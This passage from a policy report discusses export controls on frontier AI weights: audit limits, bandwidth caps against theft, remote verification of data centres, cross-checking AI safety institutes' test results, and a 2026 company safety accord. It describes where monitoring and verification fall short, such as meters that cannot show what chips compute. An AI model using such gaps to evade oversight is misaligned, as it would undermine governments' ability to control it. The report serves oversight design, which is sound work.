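Weights leave a company among its ordinary internet traffic, where officials are unlikely to notice them. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006) calls control over such transfers critical to the credibility of members' national systems. An exporter can also break the rules without sending anything. In a study of four cases involving missile technology or software, SIPRI (2024) includes "making available" a controlled item among the violations. An employee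 who puts weights in a folder that a foreign contractor can open may therefore have broken the rules.

An audit can reveal a lot about an honest or careless company. Access logs record who opened the weights file, backup records list the copies, and hashes confirm that each copy is the licensed version. Auditors can also use digital forensics to look for deleted files and altered logs. But they can examine only the machines they know about. If an engineer copied the weights to a private disk two years ago and the logs from that day are missing, the auditors can report the gap but cannot locate the copy. The same limit applies when the hospitals' licence ends, because an empty server does not prove that they deleted every copy.

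The Canadian test would help prosecutors because they would only need to show that someone abroad could realistically have opened the file. But it would also turn ordinary cloud storage mistakes into export violations, which companies might then hide instead of reporting.

Security standards for stored weights make theft harder and give auditors something specific to check, such as the number of people who hold keys. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The third is meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal staff, and it would be a natural minimum for the draft entry.

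Limiting how fast data can leave the servers is one of the more useful precautions. Kimi K3's weights total about 12.5 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could send them out in three and a half hours. At 10 megabits a second, which is more than enough for the text a few hundred doctors would read, it would take more than 14 days, and the security team would have a fair chance of noticing. A speed limit doesn't stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the standard also has to cover the building and the staff.

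Employees may be the best source of evidence about deliberate violations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists whistleblower protection alongside audits, software records and special hardware as ways to check developers' claims. A member could make this protection a condition of the licence with little added burden.

### What members can verify from outside

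Governments that distrust each other will rarely admit each other's auditors, so they need checks that work from a distance. The UN board's scientists think computing power is among the most promising things to verify, because large-scale AI development needs data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. In an export arrangement, monitoring data centres would mainly expose developers that understated their training compute to stay below the filter.

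Members can check public releases by downloading them, but a private copy is nearly impossible to find. About 32,000 chips could train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days. They would draw roughly 45 megawatts if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and satellites and electricity companies can find a site that large. A model the size of Kimi K3 can run on 64 chips, which need only about 90 kilowatts and would fit in an office basement.

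Seeing a data centre does not show which model it is running. The UN board suggests fitting tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, but these would show only how hard the chips were working, not what they were computing. Future chips might make it possible to verify more, though expert views on developing them range from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A company could also avoid checks tied to a location by renting computing power in another country.

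An arrangement should therefore not claim that it can detect a quiet sale of weights, because it would lose credibility with the first leak.

### Accepting another state's test results

If each member insisted on running its own test, a developer with customers and storage sites in five countries might have to wait for five institutes to test the same model. The weeks of delay would matter far more than the cost of the tests.

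Members can safely accept a result that goes against the tester's interest. If the British institute finds that a British model belongs on the list, other members have little reason to doubt it. If it clears a British model that scored 43%, they may suspect it of protecting a national company, and a second institute should repeat part of the test. An institute testing a rival's model might be tempted to find danger, so in that case a second institute should check a finding that the model belongs on the list.

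The two institutes' scores also have to be comparable. The American and British institutes have tested Kimi K3 together, but their separate tests use very different token limits. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. A common protocol would have to fix the agent software, the token limit, the number of attempts and how to treat runs that crash. It should also require institutes to share the hash of the tested file and the full records of the runs.

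Members could check that the protocol works by having each institute test the same dozen open models and publish its scores. When a model's true success rate is near 50%, two competent institutes using separate sets of 400 tasks could get scores that differ by up to about 7 percentage points by chance. If their scores regularly differed by 15 points, members would have to find out why before accepting each other's results on a closed model.

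If a foreign authority refused an export license based on the classified American benchmark for cyber capabilities, it could not defend the refusal on appeal.

Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, might help keep the test tasks secret. As the UN board describes it, a developer supplies a model, an evaluator supplies a test, and both sides inspect the program that combines them. Each then learns the final score but nothing else about the other's material. In principle, the United States could test a Chinese model on secret tasks without obtaining its weights.

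The board warns that this protection would probably not hold against every state. It would also hide the records of the runs, which testers need to catch cheating. The board's other suggestion is a neutral data centre that rivals build and guard together, where inspectors from both sides could read the records. The centre would take much longer to arrange, and the inspectors would see some of the secret tasks.

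### How much company promises can replace

Six companies have promised to carry out some of these checks themselves. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board is to oversee the other three layers.

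The White House announced the accord's first public timetable on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each will aim for its board committee to meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist.

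These checks could save a licensing authority a lot of work. An auditor already examining how a company monitors its models could also count the copies of the weights and confirm who can access them. Companies are better placed than officials to notice a customer's suspicious requests.

However, the accord is a poor substitute for a state's own test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could report on similar models in ways that nobody can compare. The auditors report to the company's board, and a foreign government has no right to see their findings. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he described the approach as "self-policing". All six companies are American,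 so the accord adds nothing to what members know about Chinese developers.

Companies have complied with informal requests this year, but under some pressure. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI did so, but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The request came in the same month as the order against Anthropic, so OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence of what companies would do if they had no reason to fear a similar order.

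A licensing authority can make the accord's audits more useful by writing them into licences. It could accept an outside auditor's report on storage and access if the auditor followed the members' standard, sent the report to the testing institute as well as the board, and had no other business with the company. A false statement in that report could then lead to the company losing its licence and, in many countries, to prosecution. The testing institute would still have to measure the model itself.
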